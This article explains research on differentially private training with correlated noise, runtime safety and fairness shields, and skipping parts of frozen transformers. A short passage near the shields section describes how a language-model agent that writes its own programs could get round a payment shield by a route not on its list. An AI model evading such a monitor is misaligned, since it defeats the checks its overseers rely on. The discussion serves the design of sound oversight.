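The result is the correct totals *Ax* plus the noise *Bz*. Changing one item by 1 changes *Bx* by at most the length of the first column of *B*, which is √(1² + 0.5² + 0.375² + …). For 1,024 steps the squares add up to 3.27, so this length is 1.81 and the noise values in *z* need a standard deviation of 1.81σ. The noise in the last total is the newest noise value plus half of the one before, three eighths of the one before that, and so on. This sum multiplies the error by 1.81 again, so the final error is 3.27σ, about a tenth of the simplest method's error.

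*Efficient and Near-Optimal Noise Generation for Streaming Differential Privacy* (Dvijotham, McMahan and colleagues, 2024) gives a general bound for checking this calculation. After *n* steps, the error is at most (1 + (0.577 + ln *n*)/π)σ, which is 3.39σ for 1,024 steps.

The drawback is that this method needs a lot of memory. The weights shrink so slowly that a noise value from 1,000 steps ago still has a weight of 0.018, so the program has to store every earlier noise value. In a model with a billion parameters, each noise value is a list of a billion numbers. At four bytes per number, 1,024 such lists take up 4.1 terabytes, while the parameters take up 4 gigabytes. For a run of a million steps with ten billion parameters, Dvijotham and colleagues put the requirement at more than 40 petabytes.

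### Using less memory

All of these methods are cases of the matrix mechanism, which Chao Li and colleagues developed for answering many questions about the same data. It splits *A* into any two tables whose product is *A* = *LR*, and releases

*L*(*Rx* + *z*) = *Ax* + *Lz*.

The worst error is σ times the length of the longest column of *R* times the length of the longest row of *L*. The columns of *R* determine how much noise privacy requires, and the rows of *L* determine how that noise accumulates in the totals. *L* also determines how much old noise the program must keep in memory. A good method therefore needs an *R* with short columns and an *L* that has short rows and that a computer can apply without storing all the old noise.

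Andersson and Rasmus Pagh, of the University of Copenhagen, have proposed two ways to do this. Their smooth binary mechanism builds a somewhat deeper tree than the usual one and fills only the positions whose binary number has as many 0s as 1s. For 1,024 steps the tree needs 14 levels, because a tree with 12 has only 924 such positions. Each item then affects exactly 7 block sums, and each total adds up exactly 7 block sums. The variance is 7 × 7σ² = 49σ², so the error is 7σ at every step. In very long streams, the method's variance is a quarter of the usual tree's worst variance. At 1,024 steps it is a little under half, because the extra depth adds some variance.

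*Streaming Private Continual Counting via Binning* (Andersson and Pagh, 2024) presents the second method, which also starts from the square root. The weights for noise from 900 and 901 steps ago are nearly the same, so the program can give them one average weight and remember only the sum of the two noise values. As training goes on, it merges more of the old noise into a small number of bins. For a stream of 50 items, 8 bins were enough, and the mean squared error was 0.35% lower than with the full square root. The error can be lower because the square root is the best choice only in the limit of very long streams. Their experiments found the same effect for up to about 10,000 steps. Andersson and Pagh could prove only that the number of bins grows roughly as √*n*, though in practice it seems to grow as slowly as log *n*.

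Dvijotham and colleagues, most of them at Google, use another method, which they call buffered linear Toeplitz noise. If each weight were a fixed fraction *q* of the one before, the program could compute the new noise as *z*_t plus *q* times the previous noise, and store only one list. If each weight is a fixed combination of the previous *d* weights, *d* lists are enough. The square-root weights don't follow such a rule, but a computer can search for weights that do and are very close to them. With four lists, or buffers, the error at 10,000 steps is within 0.1% of the square root's. But the program has to choose the weights for a planned length of training, and the error can grow quickly if training runs longer.

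Four buffers are far fewer than 1,024, but each is still as large as the model. Christoph Lampert has worked on reducing this memory further with Nikita Kalinin, a doctoral student who, according to ISTA, won a Google fellowship in November. Their *Banded Square Root Matrix Factorization* (2024) contains a formula for the square root that also covers two common features of training: momentum, which carries part of each correction over to the next, and weight decay, which keeps parameters small. Their later methods limit how far back the noise can reach.

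In these later methods, the program adds new noise at each step and subtracts part of the noise it added before. *Back to Square Roots* (2025), by Kalinin, Lampert and two co-authors, takes the fractions from the square root: 1/2 of the last noise value, 1/8 of the one before, 1/16 of the one before that, and so on up to a chosen limit. *DP-λCGD* (2026) goes back only one step and subtracts a fraction λ of the last noise value, where λ can be any number between 0 and 1.

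The 1,024-step example shows how much the choice of λ matters. The noise on item *t* is *z*_t − λ*z*_{t−1}, so in the running total most of the terms cancel and what remains is

*z*_t + (1 − λ)(*z*₁ + … + *z*_{t−1}).

A larger λ removes more of the old noise. But an attacker can exploit the pattern of cancellation, so the noise values must be larger by a factor of about 1/√(1 − λ²). With λ = 1/2, the fraction that the square root suggests, the final error is 18.5σ. The best choice is λ ≈ 0.97, which makes the noise values about four times as large as σ but reduces the final error to 5.7σ. This error is smaller than the smooth tree's, even though the program uses only one old noise value.

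It does not have to store that one either, because a computer's random numbers come from a deterministic program. The training program can save the generator's state and produce the same noise again later. Generating the noise twice takes extra computing time but almost no memory.

| Method | Worst error over 1,024 steps | Old noise to store, in lists the size of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh noise on every item | 32σ | None |
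| Binary tree | 10.5σ | Up to 10 |
| Smooth binary tree | 7σ | 7 |
| Cancelling 97% of the last noise | 5.7σ | None, if regenerated |
| Buffered linear Toeplitz, four buffers | About 3.3σ | 4 |
| Square root | 3.27σ | Over 1,000 |

Andersson and Kalinin published *Beyond Square Roots* in May with Lampert and two researchers at the University of Helsinki. The paper fills the gap between these methods by replacing the square root of the table with a power γ that the user can adjust. At γ = 0 no noise cancels and the method is ordinary DP-SGD. At γ = 1 each step cancels all the noise of the step before. Kalinin and colleagues found that with little memory the best γ is usually much closer to 1 than to 1/2, which fits the example above. They also proved error bounds for training that uses each record several times, as most training does. Much of the remaining work concerns these repeated passes,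 because they raise the sensitivity and the simple table no longer applies.

### How low the error can go

Monika Henzinger's results help explain why researchers now concentrate on memory. In 2023 she, Jalaj Upadhyay and Sarvagya Upadhyay proved that splitting *A* by its square root gives the smallest possible mean squared error, apart from terms that become negligible in long streams. Bounds by Dvijotham and colleagues show that another split could also reduce the error at the worst step only slightly, by at most 0.365σ. For 1,024 steps, no matrix mechanism can get that error below about 2.9σ.

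Henzinger and the Upadhyays also considered completely different kinds of algorithms, and proved that the mean squared error of every private method must grow at least as fast as (log *n*)². This bound requires δ to be below a threshold that shrinks as ε grows, as Bhowmik and Hasan (2026) explain in *Costs of Arbitrary Real Matrix Factorizations for Pure-DP Continual Counting*. But δ should become smaller as the dataset grows, and for such small values the bound was too low.

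Harrison and Leeman of Google closed this gap in the autumn of 2026. If δ is 1/*n* or less, the mean squared error of any private method must grow as (log *n*)³, even if the method can see the whole stream in advance. The old binary tree already achieves this rate with Laplace noise, which has a sharper peak than the bell curve and needs no δ. In 2025, Andersson and three co-authors had found that Laplace noise can have a lower error bound than the Gaussian square root when δ is small enough.

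New methods can therefore improve only the constant factors, but these can be large. With the Gaussian noise of the worked example, the tree's worst error in long streams is about 4.5 times that of the best matrix mechanism. Arkhipov and Kalinin (2026), in *Improved Error Bounds for Pure Differentially Private Continual Counting via Matrix Factorization*, also improved on the tree's constant for δ = 0. Harrison and Leeman's theorem provides little information about constants. Its proof assumes a stream of at least e^5500 items, a number with more than 2,000 digits, so the theorem describes a trend and doesn't limit what anyone can achieve in 1,024 steps.

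AI did a good deal of this mathematics. Harrison and Leeman wrote that they worked interactively with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and several of Google's Gemini models, starting from a partial solution by Konstantina Bairaktari and Kasper Green Larsen. Upadhyay (2026) calls the proof Astra's in *On GPT Astra's Proof of Lower Bound on Differentially Private Continual Counting*. The same tools may let Andersson prove more in his project than a postdoc could have hoped to a few years ago, but other people may also use them to prove his theorems first.

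### Accuracy in trained models

The best public test of private training at scale is Google's VaultGemma, a language model with a billion parameters. Google trained it with differential privacy from the start, and at its release it was the largest such model with public parameters. *VaultGemma* (2025) reports a guarantee of ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words).

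Google compared it with Gemma 3 1B, a non-private model of the same size, and with GPT-2, a slightly larger model that OpenAI released in 2019. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) adds a measure of how many factual claims in the text a model generates are correct.

| Test (% correct) | VaultGemma, ε ≤ 2 | Gemma 3 1B, not private | GPT-2 1.5B, not private |
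|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science questions) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| SIQA (social situations) | 46.2 | 49.3 | Not reported |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
| Claims about AI | 43.2 | 51.9 | 27.7 |
| Claims about science | 39.5 | 50.4 | 39.1 |

Google concluded that private training now produces models about as useful as non-private ones from roughly five years earlier. The loss is greatest in general knowledge, where VaultGemma correctly answers fewer than a third as many questions as Gemma 3. That makes sense, because the noise that hides a private detail about one person also hides a fact that appears in only a few documents. Part of Gemma 3's lead probably comes from improvements unrelated to privacy, since VaultGemma uses the data and training recipe of the older Gemma 2.

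Google also tested whether VaultGemma had memorised its training data. It took about a million samples, gave the model 50 tokens from each, and checked whether the model reproduced the next 50. VaultGemma never did, even approximately, while every non-private Gemma model did at a detectable rate.

VaultGemma doesn't use the correlated noise that Andersson studies. Google trained it with plain DP-SGD, which adds fresh noise at each step, and used random batches of about 518,000 sequences. The noise is small compared with the sum of so many slopes. Random selection also adds some privacy, since an attacker doesn't know which steps used a given record. The tenfold gain in the 1,024-step example leaves out this effect, so correlated noise would help less in training like VaultGemma's. Correlated noise helps more when a company can't pick its batches at random, as when it trains a model on people's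 phones and has to use whichever phones are available. Andersson and Pagh mention that Google has used running totals with correlated noise for next-word prediction on phones.

The evidence for ISTA's own methods comes from smaller experiments. Kalinin and colleagues report that, compared with earlier ways of correlating the noise, their adjustable method is more accurate on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard collections of small images, and on IMDb film reviews. These results are useful for comparing methods, but they are weak evidence of how much performance a large language model would lose by protecting privacy.

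Theory offers some hope that larger models won't lose ever more accuracy to privacy. DP-SGD adds noise to every parameter, so the total noise grows with the size of the model, and many earlier error bounds became worse as a result. Simone Bombari and Marco Mondelli, whose group at ISTA studies the mathematics of learning, found a case where a large model can avoid this problem. *Privacy for Free in the Over-Parameterized Regime* (2024) proves that in one type of model the loss of accuracy from privacy shrinks towards zero as the amount of data grows, provided that the model has enough parameters. This model has a first layer of fixed random numbers and learns only the last layer. A transformer is much more complicated, and VaultGemma's results show that privacy still reduces performance there.

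### What the proof leaves out

The larger the ε in a proof of differential privacy, the weaker the guarantee. Companies can truthfully call a model differentially private at ε = 10, where the definition allows an outcome to be 22,000 times as likely with a person's record as without it. Real attacks often achieve much less than the definition allows, so such a model may still be fairly safe in practice, but the evidence for that comes from testing rather than from the proof.

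VaultGemma's training data contained about 13 trillion tokens, or roughly 12.7 billion sequences, so 1/*n* is about 0.8 × 10⁻¹⁰. Google's δ is slightly above this, although the usual advice is to keep δ far below 1/*n*. The risk is smaller than this suggests, because Gaussian noise doesn't fail by publishing a whole record at random. For the same model, a smaller δ would come with a somewhat larger ε.

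The choice of what counts as one record matters more. VaultGemma's guarantee covers individual sequences, not whole documents or people. A long document can extend over several sequences, and Google's sampling could include the same document up to seven times. For a change in *k* records, the general rule multiplies ε by *k* and raises δ to δ(e^{kε} − 1)/(e^ε − 1). If one sequence occurs seven times, ε rises from 2 to 14 and δ to about 2 in 100,000. The probability of an outcome could then change by a factor of 1.2 million. An upper limit this high guarantees almost no privacy, though Google's memorisation test suggests that the real leakage is far lower.

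Facts that many people write down are even harder to protect. Suppose Anna's phone number appears in 50 documents by different people. Each document has its own protection, but the model may learn the number from all of them together, just as it learns the capital of France. A company that trains on its users' messages can treat everything one user wrote as a single record, which requires more noise. This protects Anna's own messages but not what her friends wrote about her. With text from the web, nobody knows which pages are about the same person. Google filtered out some personal information before training, which helps with such cases but is not part of the proof.

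The guarantee also doesn't always cover the whole system. VaultGemma's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, is not private. If a company applies differential privacy only when it adapts an existing model to new data, everything the model learned earlier remains unprotected.

The proofs assume real numbers with unlimited precision, but computers round. Dvijotham and colleagues warn that rounding can break the guarantee, because some rounded results may be possible with one dataset and impossible with another. Noise that takes only whole-number values avoids the problem, and Andersson and Pagh expect that their binning method could use it easily, since the method only adds noise values together. If a method regenerates old noise, the program must also keep the saved states of the random number generator as secret as the data, because anyone who obtained them could recompute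 the noise and subtract it.

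## Monitoring at run time: correcting unsafe or unfair decisions as they are made

Filip Cano, a postdoc in Thomas Henzinger's group, works on shields, which are programs that monitor an AI system's decisions while people are using it and change those that would break a stated rule. ISTA lists his project as "Adaptive Enforcement of Safety and Fairness of AI Decision Makers at Runtime". The project's goal is to make corrections that people can understand and that disrupt the system no more than necessary.

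Cano finished his doctorate at Graz University of Technology in March 2025, and his thesis, *Towards Responsible AI*, includes shields for fairness. By July 2025, half a year before Camp signed, he was publishing from ISTA. The European Research Council supported his main 2026 paper. Camp's money supports research that was already under way, as it does with Andersson.

### Checking, monitoring and enforcing

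Engineers usually verify a system before anyone uses it, by testing it or by proving that it keeps a rule in every situation they have modelled. A monitor observes the running system's decisions and estimates whether they are still safe or fair, but doesn't change them. A shield enforces the rule by overruling decisions that would break it. The computer scientist Sebastian Junges explains in *Runtime Assurance and Enforcement* that verification in advance isn't enough because it can require too many resources and can depend on assumptions about the environment that later stop being true.

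Fairness is another reason to monitor a system at run time, because a system can be fair on average and still be unfair for a while. *Energy Shields for Fairness* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) gives the example of a website that shows ads from two companies. If both have paid the same and the site picks between them by tossing a coin, each gets half of the ads in the long run. But after 20 ads, there is a 26% chance that one company has had more than 60% of them.

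How much a monitor can find out depends on what its designers may assume. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, start with a system that accepts people with a fixed but unknown probability. After *t* decisions, the observed acceptance rate is within

√(ln(2/δ) / (2*t*))

of the true probability, with a confidence of 1 − δ. At 95% confidence this is 14 percentage points after 100 decisions and 4 points after 1,000. If the probability changes, the same monitor can be confidently wrong. A system might accept 90% of people for a long time and then 10% for equally long, so that the overall rate is a half, and the monitor would report a strong bias during the first phase. Without any assumptions, no monitor can estimate the long-run rate at all, because a system that has rejected everyone so far may start accepting everyone tomorrow.

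Henzinger's group has built monitors for several more complex cases. *Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2023) covers systems that are retrained on data influenced by their own past decisions. In *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025), Henzinger and his co-authors check a safety proof piece by piece while the system runs.

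### How a safety shield works

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) uses a delivery drone as its standard example. The drone's software has learned to fly by reinforcement learning, which means trying out actions and receiving rewards. To build a shield, engineers first need a model of the environment. They divide the map into cells and list where each action can take the drone. In a southwest wind, for instance, a drone that flies north may end up in the cell to the north or the one to the northeast. The model can leave out anything that doesn't affect safety, such as the temperature or the drone's destination. The engineers also need a formal rule, which in this example is that the drone must never enter a cell with a building in it.

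Forbidding moves that lead straight into a building isn't enough. In some cells next to a building, the wind can push the drone into the wall whatever the drone does, so it must not enter those cells either. A computer finds all such cells by working backwards. It starts with *S*₀, the set of all cells without a building, and repeats the step

*S*_{k+1} = the cells in *S*_k that have at least one action whose every possible outcome is also in *S*_k

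until no more cells drop out. The cells that remain form the winning region. From each of them the drone has an action that keeps it inside the region, whatever the wind does, so it can keep the rule for ever.

In flight, the shield checks each action the drone chooses and allows it if every possible outcome stays inside this region. Otherwise, the shield substitutes a safe action, preferably the one most similar to the drone's choice. Alternatively, it can give the drone a list of safe actions to choose from beforehand. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) stressed in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* that neither version requires knowledge of how the drone's software works. That makes the method attractive for neural networks, whose inner workings are hard to analyse.

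Könighofer and colleagues tested a shield in a simulation with a second drone that they assumed would try to collide with the first. The shielded drone never broke the rule, even during training, and learned its delivery task much faster than the unshielded one. The unshielded drone eventually learned to avoid collisions, but only after many of them.

Ruling out every risk can be too strict. In another simulation, the wind had a 5% chance of displacing the drone, and a shield that allowed no risk sent it on a long detour around the buildings. Drones allowed a 3% or 5% risk over the next 20 steps learned faster and earned more reward than either the zero-risk drone or one without a shield.

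But such limits apply afresh at each step, and the risks add up. Suppose the limit is a 10% chance of a crash within four steps, and a certain manoeuvre causes a crash 10% of the time. The shield permits the manoeuvre every time, because the drone could fly safely afterwards. A drone that performs it four times in a row has a 34% chance of crashing (1 − 0.9⁴). *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Le Court and colleagues, 2025) describes a shield with a strict guarantee for this kind of probabilistic rule, provided that its designers know how the dangers in the environment behave.

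Researchers at ISTA were working on shields long before Cano arrived. In 2019, Henzinger, Krishnendu Chatterjee and four co-authors published *Run-Time Optimization for Learned Controllers through Quantitative Games*. They treated the learned controller and its shield as two players in a game, and looked for the shield that achieves good performance with the least interference.

### A shield for fairness

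Cano, Henzinger and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness Shields*, applied the idea to systems that accept or reject people, such as applicants for a job or a loan. The co-authors were Bettina Könighofer, Konstantin Kueffner and Kaushik Mallik. The rule they mainly use is demographic parity, which requires two groups to have similar acceptance rates. If *n*_A people from group A have applied and the system has accepted *a*_A of them, and likewise for group B, the gap is

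| *a*_A/*n*_A − *a*_B/*n*_B |

and it must not exceed a permitted value κ after *T* decisions. They also studied equal opportunity, which compares acceptance rates only among people who deserve to be accepted, such as borrowers who will repay.

Suppose a classifier accepts 6 of 10 applicants from group A and 3 of 10 from group B. The gap in acceptance rates is 0.3, but the permitted gap is 0.2. Changing one decision is enough to correct this, either by accepting one more applicant from B (6/10 and 4/10) or by rejecting one more from A (5/10 and 3/10). An employer who has all 20 applications at once could change the most borderline decision.

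A shield usually has to decide about each applicant before the next one arrives. Cano and colleagues therefore give each change a cost *c* and look for the shield that keeps the rule with the lowest expected cost. Let *v*(*h*) be the lowest expected cost of all future changes after the history *h*. When all *T* decisions are over, *v*(*h*) is 0 if the gap is at most κ and infinite if it is larger. Before that,

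*v*(*h*) = Σ_x θ(*x*) × min{ *v*(*h*, keep), *c* + *v*(*h*, change) }.

The sum covers every possible next applicant *x*, described by group, recommendation and cost, and θ(*x*) is the probability that *x* comes next. A computer solves the equation by dynamic programming, working backwards from the last decision. When a real applicant arrives, the shield keeps or changes the recommendation, whichever has the lower expected cost.

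There are about 10⁶⁰ possible histories of 100 applicants, far too many to list. But the gap depends only on four counts, namely how many people from each group have applied and how many of them got in. That leaves about 4.6 million cases, which an ordinary computer can handle in a second.

### Deciding before the later applicants are known

The worked example becomes harder when the applicants come one by one. Suppose 18 of the 20 have applied, and the system has accepted 6 of 10 from group A and 3 of 8 from group B. Assume that each remaining applicant is equally likely to come from either group, that the classifier is equally likely to recommend either decision, and that every change costs 1. The recursion then gives these expected costs for the 19th applicant:

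| Group | Recommendation | Cost of keeping it | Cost of changing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Accept | Infinite | 1.5 |
| A | Reject | 0.5 | Infinite |
| B | Accept | 0 | Infinite |
| B | Reject | Infinite | 1 |

If the 19th applicant comes from B and the shield lets a rejection stand, B's rate becomes 3/9. If the last applicant then comes from A, A's rate becomes 6/11 or 7/11, and the gap is 0.21 or 0.30. Both gaps would break the rule, so the shield has to accept the 19th applicant.

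This change may turn out to be unnecessary. If the last applicant also comes from B and the classifier recommends acceptance, B would have reached 4/10 without the change. The shield makes the change anyway because the rule must hold whoever comes next. On average, it makes 0.75 changes to the last two decisions.

When nearly all applicants come from one group, the shield may have to accept or reject most of them regardless of how good they are. Suppose the first 99 of 100 applicants come from group A and the last comes from group B. B's acceptance rate will be either 0 or 1, so with a permitted gap of 0.2, the shield must already have accepted at most 20% or at least 80% of the applicants from A. Cano and colleagues point out the same problem for smaller gaps, but expect such queues to be rare in most applications.

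### Repeated periods

Companies and regulators often check fairness every quarter or year, and Cano and colleagues designed three shields for these periodic checks. The simplest, Static-Fair, reuses the same shield in each period, which can leave a large gap in acceptance rates when the periods are combined. Suppose 1 person from group A and 49 from group B apply in one period, and the system rejects them all. In the next, 49 people from A and 1 from B apply, and it accepts them all. The gap is 0 in each period, but over both periods A's acceptance rate is 49/50 and B's is 1/50, a gap of 0.96.

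The Static-BW shield ("bounded welfare") avoids this by keeping both groups' acceptance rates within the same narrow band, such as 40% to 60%, in every period. The overall rates must then fall within the band too. With this band, the shield does nothing unless at least five people from each group apply in each period. The Dynamic shield recalculates its plan at the start of each period from the whole history. It also needs enough applicants from both groups, but it can use those from earlier periods.

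Cano and colleagues simulated ten periods of 50 decisions each:

| Shield | Runs that met demographic parity | Runs that met equal opportunity |
|---|---|---|
| Static-Fair | 95.7% | 100% |
| Static-BW | 83.1% | 56.4% |
| Dynamic | 100% | 100% |

The Dynamic shield also lost the least accuracy when enforcing demographic parity, 0.5% to 2.1% at a permitted gap of 0.1. Its drawback is the extra calculation between periods, which is more practical for a bank than for a system that places online ads.

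### Fairness gained and accuracy lost

The experiments used four standard datasets: Adult (incomes from a US census), COMPAS (criminal defendants and whether they reoffended), German Credit, and Bank Marketing. On each dataset, Cano and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier and four others using methods that discourage bias. Without a shield, the classifiers broke demographic parity in 42% to 44% of runs and equal opportunity in 65%. With a shield for a fixed number of decisions, they never broke either criterion. The proof already implies this, so the loss of accuracy is the more informative result.

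The losses below are for the ordinary classifier with a permitted gap of 0.1. The last column, calculated from the published accuracy figures, gives the relative loss from rejecting everyone.

| Dataset and attribute | Loss, demographic parity | Loss, equal opportunity | Loss from rejecting everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, gender | 1.9% | 11.7% | 11.7% |
| Bank Marketing, age | 8.7% | 3.0% | 2.8% |
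| COMPAS, race | 1.0% | 18.9% | 15.9% |
| German Credit, gender | 0.5% | 54.4% | 60.3% |

Enforcing demographic parity took little intervention except on the Bank Marketing dataset. The smaller age group there makes up only 2.6% of the people, so 100 applicants include about two or three of them, and a single decision can change the group's acceptance rate by a half or a third.

For equal opportunity, the losses are close to those from rejecting everyone, and the shield probably did nearly that. Rejecting everyone treats deserving people from both groups equally, and nothing that happens later can break the fairness limit, but such a program would be useless to a lender. When the permitted gap was loosened to 0.2, the loss on German Credit for gender fell to about 25%. The Dynamic shield lost only 9% on that test even with a gap of 0.1, but in about half of all its equal-opportunity runs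 the conditions for its guarantee didn't hold, and it stops intervening when they don't.

### Gentler corrections

The 2024 shields do nothing for long stretches and then overrule the classifier completely. In a 2026 paper, Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner replace them with an "energy shield", which intervenes at random, but more often the further the decisions have drifted from the target.

Take the website with two advertisers again, and suppose it shows company A's ad only 30% of the time although A should get half. Whenever the site picks B, the shield switches to A with some probability. In the long run this probability has to settle at

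(0.5 − 0.3) / (1 − 0.3) ≈ 0.29.

The site picks B 70% of the time, and the shield switches 29% of those ads, which adds the missing 20 percentage points. Cano and colleagues proved that the average converges to the target if the shield has the right strength at the target. The share of all decisions that the shield changes converges to the difference between the original rate and the target, which is 20% here.

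They also proved a short-term guarantee. If the long-run average lies in the middle of the permitted interval, at a distance *d* from either end, the probability that the average is outside the interval after *t* decisions is at most 2e^(−*td*²/32). For an interval from 0.4 to 0.6, this limit guarantees nothing for the first 2,200 or so decisions, because it is above 1. After 20,000 decisions it is 0.4%. For shorter runs, a computer can calculate the probability exactly, which takes longer but gives a useful answer.

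On Adult, COMPAS and German Credit, the energy shield ended with an average gap of 0.026 after 500 people, compared with 0.036 for Static-Fair and 0.072 for the Dynamic shield. It made about 25 changes, roughly as many as Static-Fair, while the Dynamic shield made 6. The comparison slightly favors the energy shield, because the Dynamic shield only had to keep the gap below 0.15. The better choice depends on whether a company wants to stay within a limit or get close to equality.

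The energy shield also works when the classifier's acceptance rate is unknown, because it can estimate the rate as it runs. If the rate keeps changing, a strong enough shield can still keep the average within an interval, but it can't guarantee convergence to a target. ISTA's title for Cano's project begins with "Adaptive", so much of the new work will probably be in this area.

### Objections

A safety shield can fail if its model is wrong. If the model marks a dangerous cell as harmless, the shield will let the drone fly into it. Fairness shields for a fixed number of decisions are less vulnerable to such errors, because their rule concerns counts that the shield controls. A wrong estimate of who will apply makes the shield less efficient, but it still keeps the rule. In their experiments, Cano and colleagues assumed that the classifier recommended acceptance half of the time. This was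 often far from true, but the guarantee still held. They also assumed that the mix of applicants stays constant, which may not hold if, for example, a bank rejects many people from one group and fewer of them then apply.

A harder problem is that definitions of fairness can conflict. On Adult, the ordinary classifier had a gender gap of 16.5 percentage points in acceptance rates and 9.6 points in equal opportunity. Training a classifier for demographic parity reduced the gap in acceptance rates to 0.2 points but widened the gap in equal opportunity to 32.8. In the data, a larger share of men than women are high earners, so a classifier that identified every high earner correctly would satisfy equal opportunity and violate demographic parity. On German Credit, however, the same training reduced both gaps between age groups from about 14 points to less than 2. A shield's owner can choose which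 definition it enforces, and that choice is a legal and political decision.

Shields can also treat similar people differently. Two applicants with identical records may get different answers because one applied when the gap was near its limit. The fairness shield receives only the applicant's group, the recommendation and the penalty for changing it, so it can't compare applicants' qualifications. A higher penalty for changing confident recommendations would help, as the shield would then mostly reverse borderline cases. Cano and colleagues suggest this, but their experiments gave every change the same penalty. Even then, the shield overrules decisions partly because of a person's group, which anti-discrimination law may forbid in hiring or lending. Cano and colleagues also suggest letting the shield correct only the AI's advice and leaving the final decision to a human expert. That would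 also bring the project closer to human oversight, which is missing from ISTA's list of aims.

Computation grows with the number of decisions. For demographic parity, doubling the horizon from 100 to 200 decisions increases the number of cases from 4.6 million to 70 million. Equal opportunity requires more counts and took 1.3 gigabytes of memory for 75 decisions, while demographic parity took 30 megabytes for 100. Splitting a long run into periods keeps the computation manageable. Safety shields can handle models with billions of states, according to Könighofer and colleagues, but real environments may need far more.

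Cano also wants the interventions to be explainable, which existing shields often aren't. Rieder, Pranger and colleagues (2025) note in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* that automatically built shields can be as hard for people to interpret as the AI systems they supervise. A fairness shield can report the current acceptance rates, but explaining why it changed one decision and not the next would mean explaining a table with millions of entries.

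### Language-model agents

Fairness shields don't need access to the classifier's internals, so they already work for a language model that accepts or rejects job applications. They are harder to apply to agents that write free text or operate other software. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (2025), which covers related fairness tools, limits its enforcement methods to systems that make a sequence of decisions and excludes those that generate outputs at random. A language model writing text is closer to the excluded kind.

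The main obstacle is stating a rule that a shield can check. Könighofer and colleagues point out that a shield can keep a drone out of any state marked "collision", but can't ensure that a vision system recognises an object correctly. Similarly, if an agent pays a company's bills, a shield can enforce "never pay one supplier more than €10,000 a week" by adding up payments, much as a fairness shield counts applicants. It can't enforce "never mislead a supplier" in the same way, because nobody has a formal definition of misleading. The company could use another language model to check each message, but the rule would then hold only as often as that model was correct.

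Even the rule about payments depends on a complete list of the agent's possible actions. An agent that can write and run its own programs may find a way to pay that isn't on the list. It is therefore safest to put the shield where every payment must pass, such as the company's connection to its bank.

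## Experiments on trained models: finding which parts an input needs

Valentino Maiorca, a postdoc in Francesco Locatello's group, aims to find out which parts of a large model a given input needs, so that the computer can skip the rest. ISTA lists his project as "Input-Conditional Inference on Frozen Transformers". The choice of parts depends on the input ("input-conditional"), while the model's parameters stay fixed ("frozen"). The project studies the inside of the model, whereas Filip Cano's shields work without any knowledge of what happens inside the AI system they supervise. ISTA expects Maiorca's approach to make AI systems easier to understand, show when their predictions may be unreliable, and reduce their energy use.

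Maiorca defended his doctoral thesis at Sapienza University of Rome on 26 January 2026, two days after ISTA announced Camp's gift. Locatello had co-supervised the thesis, and Maiorca had already worked at ISTA as a visitor, so ISTA again picked someone whose work it knew. Maiorca and Marco Pegoraro, another of the four winners, published a paper with Locatello in 2024 on comparing the internal representations of different models. The new project doesn't seem to have produced a paper yet, so the evidence on it comes from Maiorca's earlier work and from other groups.

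### Inside a transformer

A transformer cuts its input into tokens (for an image, small patches) and turns each token into a list of *d* numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers, each containing attention heads and a feed-forward block. In Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, *d* is 4,096 and there are 32 layers.

Attention heads move information between tokens. In the sentence "Anna lost her keys", a head might copy information about Anna to the position of "her". To do this, it calculates how relevant each earlier token is to the current one and averages the information from those tokens, weighted by relevance. The feed-forward block then processes each token separately.

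Neither kind of part replaces the list of numbers. Each adds its output to the list, and researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2024), in *ResiDual Transformer Alignment with Spectral Decomposition*, write the final output as

*Y* = *X*₀ + (*H*₁ + *H*₂ + …) + (*M*₁ + *M*₂ + …),

where *X*₀ is the input, each *H* is the output of one attention head and each *M* is the output of one feed-forward block. They leave aside a rescaling step at the end.

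Because the parts only add to the stream, a researcher can measure what one of them contributed. A part can also be skipped, since the next one still receives a list of the right length. Suppose head A adds 3 to the model's score for the answer "Paris", head B adds 1, and a later feed-forward block subtracts 0.5, for a total of 3.5. Subtracting A's contribution leaves 0.5. But if the computer skips A, the feed-forward block receives a different list and might add 1 instead of subtracting 0.5, for a total of 2. Subtracting a part's output from the final sum therefore doesn't always predict the result of skipping that part.

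### Removing parts, skipping them, or training for selective use

Pruning permanently removes parts of a model. Engineers measure how important each part is on sample texts and delete the least important parts. The smaller model needs less memory and uses the same parts for every input.

Maiorca's project is about input-dependent skipping, which keeps all of a model's parts but runs only some of them. The selection can change with every input or even every token.

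Other models are trained from the start to use only some of their parts. A mixture-of-experts model has many alternative feed-forward blocks in each layer and sends each token to a few of them. Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B, for example, uses about 2.7 billion of its 14.3 billion parameters for each token. The blocks can adapt to this selective use during training. A frozen model was trained with all of its parts running, so it has not adapted to working without some of them.

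Skipping requires a router, a small program that decides which parts to run. *LayerRoute* (2026) puts a very simple one before each layer. The router averages the stream over all the tokens, multiplies each number in the average by a learned weight, and adds up the results and a constant. If the sum is above zero, the layer runs. Otherwise the stream passes on unchanged. For a model with 24 layers and lists of 896 numbers, the routers have only 21,528 parameters in total.

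*LayerRoute* keeps the original parameters frozen but, like several other methods, trains small additional tables of numbers that alter the attention heads. This makes it easier to keep the model accurate, because the additions can be trained to make up for the missing layers. In a strictly frozen model, accuracy depends only on the router's choices.

### Heads that specialise

Maiorca's earlier experiments suggest that a narrow task needs only a few heads. Basile and colleagues tested this on OpenCLIP-L, which classifies images by comparing them with written class names. In one test, they kept only the outputs of some heads in the final sum, choosing the 5% that did best on labelled examples. In another, they kept all the heads and learned a weight for each.

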